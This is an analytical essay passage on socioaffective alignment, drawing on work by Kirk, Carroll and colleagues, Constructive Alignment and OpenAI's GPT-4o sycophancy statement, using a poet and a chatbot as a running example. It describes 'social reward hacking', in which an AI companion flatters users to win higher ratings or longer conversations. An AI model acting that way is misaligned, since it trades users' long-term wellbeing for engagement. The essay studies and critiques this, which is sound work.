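Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that developers can't judge an AI companion by its individual replies. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI system to a person's goals while recognising that the relationship changes those goals. They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues such as flattery to get higher ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the person's long-term wellbeing. This can happen even if neither the developer nor the user intends it.

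Kirk and colleagues identify three conflicts within a person that a developer would have to consider. People may want comfort now and growth later, help with decisions while still making their own choices, and an AI's company without losing touch with other people. They connect these conflicts to self-determination theory's needs for competence, autonomy and connection. A chatbot that rewrites every weak line satisfies a poet today but may leave them less able to fix the next one. One suggestion is to add obstacles. For example, the chatbot might ask the poet to try a revision before offering its own.

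The paper sensibly calls for studies of real people over time, better theories of when an AI has influenced someone, and tools that warn users about patterns they would not endorse, but it does not test any remedy. To warn the poet that they have begun to write for praise, a company would need to monitor their drafts and moods for months, and those records would also help the company keep the poet using the app.

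### Who decides which preferences count

All these remedies give designers some power over which preferences count. Someone has to choose when to ask for a rating, what a reflective poet would want, how much change is too much and what the baseline is. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the limits it proposes are one possible set. A company could abuse this power by dismissing any preference it disliked as the product of influence. A poet who sincerely loves short, cheerful verse would have good reason to resent a chatbot that kept steering them back to elegies.

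Developers who simply give people what they ask for are still choosing which preferences to favour. Training on immediate clicks, for example, favours the preferences people have just after reading a reply. Carroll and colleagues argue that every current method involves such a choice, usually unstated.

Letting users decide in advance how an AI should respond helps only partly, because they may change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant complies, her earlier instruction had no effect, but if it refuses, it overrules what she wants now. The same problem arises when a poet asks a chatbot for harsh criticism in January and for kindness in March, and the chatbot may also have helped cause that change.

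User settings would at least avoid imposing one answer on everyone. OpenAI's statement on withdrawing the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. But in studies people often choose the more flattering chatbot, so settings could also let users start the loop themselves. *Constructive Alignment* suggests stricter requirements for systems with more influence. On that view, a program that checks the poet's spelling can simply follow instructions, but a companion that reads every draft for years should meet a higher standard.
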